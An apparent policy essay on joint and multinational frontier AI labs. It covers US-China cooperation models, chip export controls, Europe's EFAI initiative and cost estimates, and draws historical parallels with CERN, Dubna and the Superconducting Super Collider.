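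American policy in late 2026 was moving away from an equal split. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes as a second-tier product. In November the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. Goldstein and Salib present their joint lab as very different from chip controls, but they give no plan for moving from one to the other. A phased exchange might work, with the United States releasing chips as China puts staff, data and money into the lab.

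Access would also have to survive a dispute between the two countries. The two essays don't specify where the lab's computers and weights would be, and a host government could shut the other country out. Two sites, each with a full copy of the weights and half of the inference chips, would protect both countries' access to existing models but not to the next one, which a country would need if the partnership collapsed in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A prudent government would therefore keep a national lab in reserve.

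The chip trade offers some evidence of this caution. AsiaOne reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China tried to develop its own chips. He thought those chips were probably many years behind. China may have other reasons for supporting its chip makers, and Bessent was defending his government's policy. Still, the pattern fits a country that doubts it can rely on supplies its rival controls.

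### Companies and money

The two governments could have the best lab in the world only if it included the companies that now lead. Goldstein and Salib's earlier essay listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the four American companies at the frontier before DeepSeek's breakthrough. If OpenAI and DeepSeek merged, the other three could still overtake the merged lab. The United States would have access to those three companies' models, but China might not.

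*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that companies will oppose a joint project that keeps them from working at the frontier, and argues that letting them profit is the most likely way to win their willing participation. Goldstein and Salib similarly offer state funding, regulatory support and access to extraordinary resources. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) quotes OpenAI's 2018 pledge about any safety-conscious, "value-aligned" project that came close to building AGI first: "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". But OpenAI would decide whether a lab half controlled by the Chinese government met that description. The pledge also applies only when the other project is close to success, while the joint lab would need OpenAI's researchers from the start.

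Companies that refused to merge could still contribute if governments paid them to license their best models to the joint lab. This would keep s high without closing or combining any companies. But each company would have to hand its most valuable secrets to a foreign competitor's government, and it would again be unclear whether the company had held back a better model.

If both countries receive nearly all of a model's benefits whoever builds it, each might wait for the other to pay. Goldstein and Salib's best defence is that these benefits include cures, scientific discoveries and economic growth, which remain valuable when neither country can dominate. Suppose the lab costs 40 and its models are worth 100 to each country. The lab is clearly worth funding, since either country would pay the whole bill if it had to, but each would still prefer the other to pay.

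Fixed contributions would mostly solve this, provided the two countries could enforce them. Threatening to withhold new models from a member that didn't pay would give each country another reason to keep a national lab, because it could lose access. Financial penalties would do less damage to the guarantee of access.

### Whether states would still expect a race

Katzke and Futerman argue that states will race to superintelligence only if they expect others to. In their trust dilemma, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, a state averages 10q points by holding back and 1 + q by racing, so it should hold back if q is above 1/9. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could prevent a race even if it were far from perfect.

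The threshold is low because a state that gets left behind scores only 1 less than it would in a race. If being dominated by a rival were worth −20 instead of 0, a state would need to be 72 percent sure that its rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman could reply that racing risks war and loss of control, so the value of a race should also be lower, which would bring the threshold back down. Governments that worry more about losing than about racing will demand much more reassurance than the original numbers imply.

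A joint lab could help even if states' expectations of each other stayed the same. If access to its models raised the value of being left behind from −20 to −5, the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back would fall from 72 to 43 percent. If access raised that value to 1, the value of an open race, holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. Guaranteed access can therefore make up for a lack of trust, provided the joint lab's model is still useful when a rival cheats.

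Changing the expectation would be harder. A government that moved its best researchers and most of its chips into the joint lab would show commitment through a visible sacrifice, and its partners might notice if leading scientists stayed away. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they think a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary civilian AI work. They consider arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable. But under a coexistence design, national labs may lawfully train large models, so an inspector would need to see inside a permitted project to judge whether it was about to overtake the joint lab.

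Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An agreement not to build superintelligence at all might meet both conditions, since separating large training clusters from military computing would hide most of the sensitive information. A promise to stay a little behind the joint lab would require much more intrusive checks, and it would not remove the risks of losing control of the AI or of a domestic takeover.

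The expectation of a race may be partly mistaken. Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. A serious American offer to merge leading labs would be strong evidence against that idea. Beijing would find the offer harder to believe if it came with tighter chip controls and speeches about American dominance.

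### Official positions in late 2026

The two governments began to cooperate on AI in 2026, though on a much smaller scale. In September they held a first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, as China's Ministry of Commerce announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month both confirmed a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

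None of these measures gives either country access to the other's models, so s is still zero in the contest model. American officials also still described their lead as something to protect. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the summit, Bessent called that lead the best defence against cyberattacks using dangerous Chinese models.

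Goldstein and Salib's own reasoning helps explain the American position. In their earlier essay, they compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot. Two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race, but a runner who starts half a mile from the finish, and whose opponent has ten miles to go, may reasonably run. A government that believes it has such a lead will see a joint lab as a sacrifice. The best argument against that view comes from their later essay, where they warn that a country falling behind might attack before its rival could finish, which would make a large lead less safe than it looks.

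Even some supporters of cooperation rule out the sharing of models that the joint lab would need. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse, but they would not negotiate over export controls or access to American models. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, because it would raise the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it. Such research could make a race less dangerous, but it would not give the loser a right to use what the winner built.

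## When the joint lab is one more competitor

The countries trailing the United States and China in AI have no lead to give up and little say in whether the two leaders cooperate. Some of their researchers and governments therefore want a joint frontier lab. This would be an outsiders' joint lab under a coexistence design. In the contest model, this kind of lab adds the most to total effort if it is efficient enough to compete.

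### Why states behind the frontier want a lab

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made the fullest case for a shared lab in a blueprint published in November 2025. The blueprint, whose 29 authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argues that a country without frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. If it buys American or Chinese systems, the supplier could copy its data, cut off its service or impose worse terms of trade. If it avoids those systems, its industry and armed forces fall behind those of countries that use them. According to the blueprint, a shared lab would solve both problems. It would make members more productive, strengthen their military capabilities and give them more weight in negotiations over AI rules.

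Some of these aims give a lab more reason to hurry than others. A country that wants secure access for its hospitals and tax offices needs only a model that works well enough, even if a better one exists elsewhere. Military strength is relative, so a model a year behind an adversary's may be worth little. The blueprint includes both kinds of aim without ranking them.

By its estimate, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Countries can share the cost of catching up because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. The blueprint projects these costs for the leaders:

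| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The projections assume that training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year and cluster costs 1.9-fold. The blueprint's notes warn that the method is unreliable and cite a much higher forecast from Anthropic's chief executive, who expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Each figure also covers only one run or one cluster, while a frontier lab pays for several runs and many experiments.

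The paper replies that members need not match American spending, because DeepSeek and the French company Mistral spent less and still built models not far below the frontier. If that is right, a joint lab is easier to build, but so is any other lab, and the number of competitors could keep growing.

Some of the hardware is already late. The blueprint depended on having five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The EU opened its call for seven of them only on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the plan was stalling by November.

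In Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose a similar international public-private lab "for the rest of the world". In the 1960s no European company could compete with Boeing on its own, so governments formed a consortium, and Airbus is now the world's largest aerospace manufacturer. The comparison suggests that latecomers can catch up, but Airbus had decades to do it.

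### The export controls of June 2026

When the blueprint appeared, losing access to American AI was still a hypothetical danger. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).

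Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote about the shutdown in *The Moonshot* within days (Leicht, 2026). He thinks the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and chose export controls because they were the strongest tool it had at short notice. He also thinks it barely considered the effect on allies.

This is more worrying for allies than a deliberate sanction would have been. A country that loses access because of a dispute can try to settle it, but no concession from Paris or Ottawa would have prevented the June shutdown. Afterwards, access deals looked less dependable and owning a model more attractive.

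In February, Leicht co-wrote a paper urging countries in this position to concentrate on adopting frontier AI. In June he still considered access deals and mutual dependence the best option, but wrote that sceptics like him had dismissed a sovereign frontier lab too readily.

The episode supports a backup more clearly than a frontier lab. The models were unavailable for 19 days, while Leicht thinks a new lab would need about two years to deploy a frontier model even if things went well. The lab would also run on American chips, which Washington could withhold under similar powers. Unlike rented models, chips already delivered would keep working after a cut-off, so the lab could keep running its current model but would struggle to train the next one.

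### What a serious attempt would cost

Leicht estimates that reaching the frontier would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. He says his figures may be far off and aims only for the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
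| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The blueprint puts the cost at several billion dollars per model and tens of billions for infrastructure. Much of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. Leicht considers the low training costs of Chinese models misleading because they cover only the final training run. A frontier lab also needs computing power for experiments, training after the main run, and the AI agents that write much of its code. Until the joint lab had good agents of its own, it would have to rent them from the labs it was trying to catch. Anthropic already limits how competitors may use its best models to develop frontier AI.

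If Leicht is closer to the truth, few groups of countries could afford to enter, and the race would gain one competitor at most.

The payments to voters and host regions exceed the whole staff budget. They include subsidised electricity for industry and dividends for people the project harms. Leicht thinks the lab would be politically vulnerable for years before it produced results, and that governments would lose interest as AI became less popular.

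He also expects the United States to try to get members to leave one at a time. It could offer Britain, for example, large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, or put pressure on a member's trade or security cooperation. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, so he thinks the likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. Each would commit most of its contribution of money, staff and infrastructure in advance and lose it if it left.

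To keep American chips coming, the coalition would threaten to withhold things the American chip supply depends on, including the Dutch lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield". Nvidia would have a strong interest in preventing such a fight, and he hopes it would lobby Washington to let the sales continue. The plan also depends on his assumption that American officials would rather tolerate a project they expect to fail than endanger their own supply.

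Leicht says readers may take the essay as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless, and he predicts that governments will not carry out the plan. Reed (2026), who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports the same prediction.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven countries and the European Commission launched a much smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists the countries as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. EFAI will be a non-profit research lab that practises open science, and it will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include the American chip designer AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. Member states plan to provide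 100 million hours of GPU time a year for five years on public computers. EFAI is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper.

The Élysée describes the research as going "beyond large language models". EFAI would take on projects too slow for venture capital and too demanding in computing and engineering for universities. It is also meant to keep AI researchers in Europe and produce start-ups. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described plans for what seems to be the same lab, with early priorities including AI agents, robotics and other physical AI, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Those plans came four months before the June export controls, so the shutdown did not produce the idea, though it may have added urgency.

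The four largest American spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune (October 2026), *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*. Amazon's share is about $220 billion, so it spends as much as EFAI's initial funding roughly every two days. But Leicht points out that such comparisons exaggerate what a new lab needs, because these companies also build data centres to serve billions of users.

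Computing time is a fairer measure. EFAI's 100 million GPU hours a year equal about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. That is less than half of the 24,000 GPUs in Jupiter, the German public supercomputer, and less than half a percent of the chips in Leicht's plan. If the GPUs were Nvidia H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed, a year's allowance would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. EFAI could train a large model with that, but it would have no computing time left for other experiments that year.

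The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. EFAI starts with roughly a billion dollars, but must spread much of it over five years. CFG's own plan for a European lab would cost about 30 times as much over three years.

EFAI's membership makes it an outsiders' joint lab, and it coexists with national labs even inside its own bloc. The Élysée says Europe must continue to support its existing AI companies, and Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, has its own frontier AI initiative to find new architectures and training methods. EFAI shows no sign yet of crowding out these other efforts. At its present size, it is more like a research institute than a competitor to build the most capable general models.

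A joint lab too small to compete could still speed up progress at the frontier by discovering something the leading labs can use. Markus Wulfmeier, a former Google DeepMind researcher, argues in an interview with SPRIND that the field has put its attention and computing power into a few recipes and left other directions open. Leicht thinks looking for a new paradigm is worthwhile but unlikely to succeed, since a lab with far more computing power would probably find a better approach first. If EFAI did find a better approach and published it, American and Chinese labs could apply it on much larger clusters.

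EFAI is separate from the industrial plans that eight companies, including Siemens, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, backed at the same summit. These plans include a privately funded chip design centre that is meant to produce its first designs by 2028. Kitson (2026) reports in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap* that concrete funding plans were not final.

### How the leaders might react

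The Oxford blueprint largely leaves out the leaders' reaction. It warns that foreign providers might cut off rented computing power if geopolitical competition intensifies, and a note says its hardware plans assume continued access to chips that American companies sell. It doesn't consider that the joint lab might itself cause a cut-off, or that American and Chinese labs might speed up to stay ahead of it.

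The blueprint predicts only one response from competing labs, a favourable one that it calls a "race to the top". Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The blueprint predicts that some would prefer a responsible lab with good pay and enough computing power, so competing labs would have to behave more responsibly to keep their staff.

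The figure of 87 overstates how many could easily move, because it includes people who left home long ago for careers in the United States. Leicht expects to pay about 150 senior researchers $5 million to $8 million a year each, and to compensate recruits for shares they give up. Pay that high would attract people with no particular interest in safety. If the most careful researchers left the leading labs, fewer people would remain there to object to a rushed release. The race to the top would work only if managers changed their practices to stop the departures. Leicht values former frontier lab employees partly because they bring their employers' techniques, which would help the joint lab close the gap.

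EFAI is unlikely to make the United States or China change its AI budget, because the lab's computing allowance for a year is smaller than the Jupiter supercomputer's output. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that when American officials argued against slowing down in September 2026, the rival they worried about was China.

A lab on Leicht's scale would be harder to ignore, but the United States could refuse to sell it chips, which would be easier than racing. In the contest model, raising an outsider's costs far enough keeps it out without any extra effort from the leaders. Refusing to sell chips would probably harm alliances more than it sped up AI. If the coalition retaliated by withholding lithography machines, American labs would get fewer new chips too. The frontier might then advance more slowly, but the American lead over China could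 shrink, and *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that the leader will cut precautions when a race is close.

The leaders might react most strongly to an entrant that stayed a little behind and gave its models away. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leicht doubted that Americans would accept an open-source lab four months behind the frontier. After developing a dangerous capability, they would have only four months to prepare defences before terrorists and hostile states had it too. Their companies would also have only four months to sell exclusive access to each model.

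That lab could reduce total effort in the race while making precautions worse. Suppose a year's exclusive use of the best model is worth 100, spread evenly over the year. If an open follower ends the exclusivity after four months, the prize falls to 33, and each of the two national labs in the contest model spends 8.3 instead of 25. But a leader that paused for three months would have only one month of its lead left. The leaders could also stay ahead of the follower by keeping their best models for internal use, which would make it harder for rivals to see how far each had got.

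Airbus shows what can happen once an entrant has fully caught up. In December 2010 it announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet. Within nine months, Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, instead of developing a new aircraft. Two MAX crashes killed 346 people, and a US House committee investigation in 2020 listed pressure to compete with the A320neo among the contributing factors. Passengers also benefited from the rivalry for decades, and one case can't establish how AI companies would behave, but it is a reason not to assume that experience will keep an established leader from rushing.

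The critics are therefore right about a lab that gets close to the frontier but wrong about one like EFAI. Governments would have to go through the dangerous part of that range to get the lab Leicht describes, and they would be most exposed to American pressure before the lab had produced a model.

### Independence and restraint

Supporters can reply that countries need some capability of their own to persuade the leaders to slow down. In her September 2026 State of the Union speech, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring leading American labs together to discuss the risks of advanced models. She also wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models and verifying what developers do. Soares and Jahangir quote Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, who says that frontier expertise,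 including the ability to evaluate AI systems, builds on itself. She thinks Europe needs technical depth, though it doesn't need to win the race to build larger models.

A lab of EFAI's size could supply some of that depth. Its researchers would know what a dangerous training result looks like and could help regulators check a company's claims. They would need access to the world's best model for this, but they would not need to build it themselves.

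Independence could also make regulation more credible. A government whose hospitals depend on one American model will hesitate to ban it, however dangerous it seems. With an adequate substitute, the government could carry out a threat to ban the model. The substitute would need enough chips to serve the whole country, but the Oxford blueprint plans for training and doesn't cover the infrastructure for everyday use.

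The most ambitious version of the reply is that the joint lab could offer to stop if the leaders stopped. This offer would influence the leaders only if they wanted the lab to stop, and by then it would be close enough to them to provoke them into speeding up. The lab would also make any agreement harder to verify, because inspectors would have another frontier developer to monitor.

Governments might use their bargaining power to get chips, cheaper models or better trade terms instead of restraint. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using the supply of AI chips first to secure access to American models, and later to bind the United States so that it can't crush weaker countries. If Washington refused, the essay would have countries turn to China. They could make that threat without a joint lab, but carrying it out could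 intensify the US-China race far more than EFAI would.

Members that want restraint could write it into the lab's founding treaty, for instance by requiring the lab to halt large training runs whenever the leaders accept comparable limits. The leaders would then know what they would get in return for slowing down. But Europe hasn't settled what it would ask for. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still has no clear red lines and hasn't decided what it would do if nobody could show that a system remained under human control.

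### Adopting AI instead of competing

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that countries behind the leaders should compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, and that they could even win that race. Von der Leyen similarly said in her September speech that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it. A year earlier, the Commission had described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence.

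Adoption adds customers without adding a competitor. The Oxford blueprint notes that frontier states use revenue from AI to pay for further development. In the contest model, if European buyers make winning worth 10 percent more, the two national labs spend 10 percent more.

Entry can have the opposite effect if it takes customers away from the leaders. Leicht thinks his coalition might have to protect its market to give the new lab a start. Suppose the coalition's buyers account for 20 of a prize of 100 and the coalition reserves them for its own lab. The two leaders then compete for 80 and spend 20 each, which lowers their total from 50 to 40. If the joint lab serves only its own market, total effort falls as long as that lab spends less than 10. The drawback is that European companies must use whatever the joint lab produces, which Leicht thinks is likely to end in disaster unless the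 lab is ambitious.

Adopters would remain exposed to a repeat of what happened in June. According to Reed, Leicht's fallback is for countries to work out what will stay scarce when intelligence is abundant and build their strategy on that. Even then, the United States would have more leverage than they do, and an incentive to rebuild its own industry and exclude them.

Leicht is equally critical of a compromise in which countries build a lab that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that second-best models won't protect anyone if Washington cuts off access to the best ones, and that importing the best ones is cheaper if it doesn't. But the June shutdown fit neither case. A slightly older model under local control would have been useful to a hospital or a ministry during those 19 days, and Leicht accepts that such models provide secure access wherever users don't need frontier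 capabilities.

A government that wants this kind of backup may not need a new lab. It could keep copies of openly released models and enough chips to run them. The blueprint's objections are that licences can restrict military and commercial use, and that governments may stop companies from releasing stronger models. Those are good reasons to maintain the skills to train a replacement, which a lab could do without trying to reach the frontier.

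## Pooling talent and money: CERN and the national accelerators

A lab that recruits the best AI researchers and buys a large share of the world's chips leaves fewer of both for other labs. Supporters of a joint lab expect it to weaken rival programmes in this way, but it can do so only if people and money move to it from the national labs. If governments find new money and the national labs replace the staff they lose, the joint lab adds to total effort. In the contest model, a joint lab owned by two rivals reduced their national effort by as much as the lab itself added, while a lab of the same size owned by outsiders reduced it by less than a quarter of that amount.

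Experienced researchers are harder to add than money. They take years to train and usually work for one lab at a time, so a national lab that loses fifty can't quickly replace them all. Governments can borrow money for a joint lab without cutting anything else. Chips fall in between, because factories can make only a limited number each year but manufacturers can expand if they expect large orders.

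### Two plans for pooling AI labs

Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, wants to pool frontier AI work mainly because people skilled in safety and security are scattered across projects. The best cybersecurity engineer helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most dangerous models. Under his plan, a small but growing group of companies and countries would first develop secure chips and data centres together. They would then do joint safety research and agree on how to proceed, and only after that pool their resources to build much more capable AI for civilian use.

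Members would commit computing power in small steps. One company might contribute 1 percent of its chips, a second would match it, the first would go to 3 percent, and so on. Members could also make promises that bind them only once enough others have joined. No member would have to take a large commercial or military risk at any one time, and the chips would come from existing labs, as the argument for pooling requires. But a growing lab can contribute chips and still have more for its own work than before. A company that doubles its chips and gives the project 3 percent of the new total keeps 94 percent more than it had originally.

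Brundage expects AI to advance faster once members of a joint project pool their work on capabilities. They would move chips from safety research to building stronger models and combine methods that each company now keeps secret. He hopes for a lead long enough to allow pauses for safety, but warns that a member with a secret project could vote to slow the joint one while its own caught up.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a US-led partnership with allies and companies that would start alongside other labs and absorb them later. The partners would first order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other buyers would already have claimed the current one. They would use those chips to train a frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. In the fourth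 phase, the remaining private and national frontier projects would join.

Governments would not force anyone to join, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. The partnership would train its own model on the chips, then pass them on to licensed organisations. Companies outside could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's model. Belfield acknowledges that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power and could leave less room for different approaches.

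During its first three phases, this plan adds another frontier lab to the race, offset only by any chips it buys that others would have bought. If the partnership lost political support before the fourth phase, its members would have paid for an extra competitor. Belfield's preferred precedent is the American-led F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs and receive different levels of access. He notes that it is notorious for delays and cost overruns. If the partnership ran several years late, frontier AI companies would keep developing their own systems in the meantime.

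### How a merger could alarm a rival

Both plans would eventually combine many Western frontier labs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging them all into one project. That project would have less reason to hurry because it would have no Western competitors. Forethought thinks this gain might be smaller than it looks, since teams inside the project could still race and regulation could restrain separate companies anyway. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, such as wanting to look more responsible than their rivals.

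Combining the West's computing power might lengthen its lead over China and give it more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to stop at a dangerous moment, even with a larger lead.

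Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would intensify racing between the United States and China. It also thinks centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because one project would hold so much power, but it stresses that both judgements are very uncertain.

A joint lab would calm the race within the bloc much less if the national labs stayed open. It could still alarm China, because a large new Western lab is threatening whether or not OpenAI and Google keep their own labs. Europe's experience with particle accelerators gives some evidence of both effects.

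### CERN and Europe's national accelerators

CERN began as a joint lab for countries that trailed the United States in physics. After the Second World War, many European physicists left for better-equipped American laboratories. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in December 1949. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi introduced a UNESCO resolution to encourage regional laboratories, and twelve European states founded CERN in 1954.

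In an essay on CERN's origins, Seifert gives much of the credit to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who wanted a project big enough to stop the loss of talent. The United States, then the leading country in physics, helped start CERN, which later became a competitor. Seifert argues that it did so partly to slow the development of nuclear weapons in Europe. But he labels the essay "~propaganda" and calls it a patchwork of inferences, so that motive is a guess.

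CERN's members remained free to run their own accelerators, but Britain could not afford to keep its two main particle physics machines going after it joined the project to build CERN's much larger Super Proton Synchrotron. It closed NINA in 1977 and Nimrod in 1978, a clear case of a joint project crowding out national ones.

West Germany helped pay for CERN and kept building accelerators at home. It founded DESY, its national accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, in 1959, the year CERN's first large proton accelerator began operating. DESY accelerated electrons instead. Its PETRA collider provided the first direct evidence of the gluon, the particle that holds quarks together, in 1979. Its HERA collider, which ran from 1992 to 2007, smashed electrons into protons, which no CERN collider did. After HERA closed, DESY used its accelerators mainly to produce X-rays for other sciences.

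DESY stayed at the forefront for decades by doing different experiments from CERN. National AI labs would find this harder because one general-purpose AI model can do most of what another does, whereas an electron collider can't do a proton collider's job. A national lab that stayed open would therefore probably compete directly with the joint one.

Cost continued to limit national accelerators long after CERN opened. Italy, a founding member, was planning its own collider, SuperB, but the government cancelled it in November 2012 because of the expense.

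CERN also took money from research that didn't compete with it. *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* (Riordan, 2010) is an interview with the British physicist who advised a 1984 inquiry into whether Britain should leave CERN and later became CERN's director-general. He explained that one research council paid for CERN and for most other British science outside medicine. CERN's budget, adjusted for inflation, had peaked in 1972, but the council's budget was shrinking while CERN's stayed fixed, so other sciences took the cuts. Britain decided to stay but pressed for lower costs and a review of CERN's management.

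A joint AI lab could have the same effect. If a government paid for it out of the science budget, it would take money from university departments but not from the companies building frontier models.

### Dubna and the world accelerator

The Soviet bloc founded its own joint laboratory two years after CERN. Eleven states signed the agreement for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, on 26 March 1956, according to JINR's *History*. The IAEA Bulletin's *Dubna* records that the Soviet government proposed the institute and gave it two existing institutes from the Academy of Sciences. *Between past and future* (2025), an article in the town's scientific newspaper, *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*, describes a hurried start for what Soviet organisers called the "Eastern Institute". They asked China to pay 10 percent of the budget, and China insisted on paying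 20. Yugoslavia declined to join because it already belonged to CERN.

These accounts don't describe Dubna as a response to CERN, though its timing and name make it look like one. The institute took over existing laboratories, so some of its initial resources were transferred rather than new. The Soviet national programme continued anyway, and in the 1960s the Soviet Union built a larger accelerator of its own at Serpukhov.

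Physicists also tried to create a lab that both blocs would own. *The Mirage of the World Accelerator for World Peace* (Kolb and Hoddeson, 1992) traces the idea from 1959, when American, Soviet and European scientists began discussing it. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane ten days before a group of American physicists set out for talks there, and the opportunity passed.

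Another attempt at a joint machine failed in 1964, partly because the Soviets thought that supporting it might rule out their national programme. Kolb and Hoddeson base this on letters that the American physicist Wolfgang Panofsky wrote in 1991, so it is a participant's memory of what the other side believed. Supporters of a joint AI lab count it as a benefit that the lab might crowd out national programmes. If Panofsky was right, that same prospect gave the Soviets a reason to refuse to join.

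Physicists revived the plan in 1975 as the "Very Big Accelerator". Their workshops led to the idea of colliding two proton beams at energies of 20 trillion electronvolts (TeV) each. In July 1983 American physicists drew on the same workshops to propose a similar machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, as a national project. Kolb and Hoddeson write that its purpose from the start was to help the United States regain its competitive edge in physics.

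Panofsky's reasoning, as Llewellyn Smith recalled it to Riordan, shows why a leading country may not want to pool its resources. He argued that a world machine could attract three times as much money, but friction between governments would reduce the useful gain to a factor of two. The United States could get the same gain by doubling its own budget, so it didn't need partners. Llewellyn Smith, who had just come from the British inquiry, could not believe that Congress would pay that much.

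### The American reaction to CERN

CERN announced the discovery of the W boson in January 1983 and found the Z boson later that year. It found both particles, which carry the weak nuclear force, by converting its Super Proton Synchrotron into a collider. In June, a New York Times editorial carried the headline "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero".

On 11 July a US government advisory panel recommended abandoning a half-finished collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory and building one with 50 times the energy. Physics Today's *DOE answers to Congress as it officially kills Brookhaven CBA* reports that the Department of Energy then cancelled the Brookhaven collider.

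The discoveries do not fully explain the Super Collider. American physicists had discussed a giant collider at a meeting in 1982, before CERN found the W, according to Tannenbaum's *Waiting for the W and the Higgs* (2016). *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018) reports that the Brookhaven collider had also had trouble with its superconducting magnets.

The documents do show that competition with CERN was a motive. President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, told American physicists that their country's "world leadership in high-energy physics has been dissipated" and that they had to regain it. In these remarks, which the Christian Science Monitor published in May 1983 as *Let's be frank about US science*, he blamed a "pork barrel squabble" among American physicists. He pointed to the colliders CERN was planning and to its hopes of drawing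 Japanese researchers and money away from the United States. He didn't mention CERN's discovery of the W boson, and its plans seem to have worried him at least as much as that discovery.

Reagan heard a similar case at a briefing on 29 January 1987, according to the Dallas Observer's *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*. An official told him that Europe led the field, the Soviet Union was gaining, and a $4.4 billion collider could restore America's lead.

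Competition also seems to have affected the design. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) argues that the Super Collider's energy of 40 TeV was mainly a political choice. By 1984 CERN had decided to plan for a 14 TeV proton collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in a tunnel it was already building for another machine. A 20 TeV American collider would have been too close in energy to the LHC to justify its cost.

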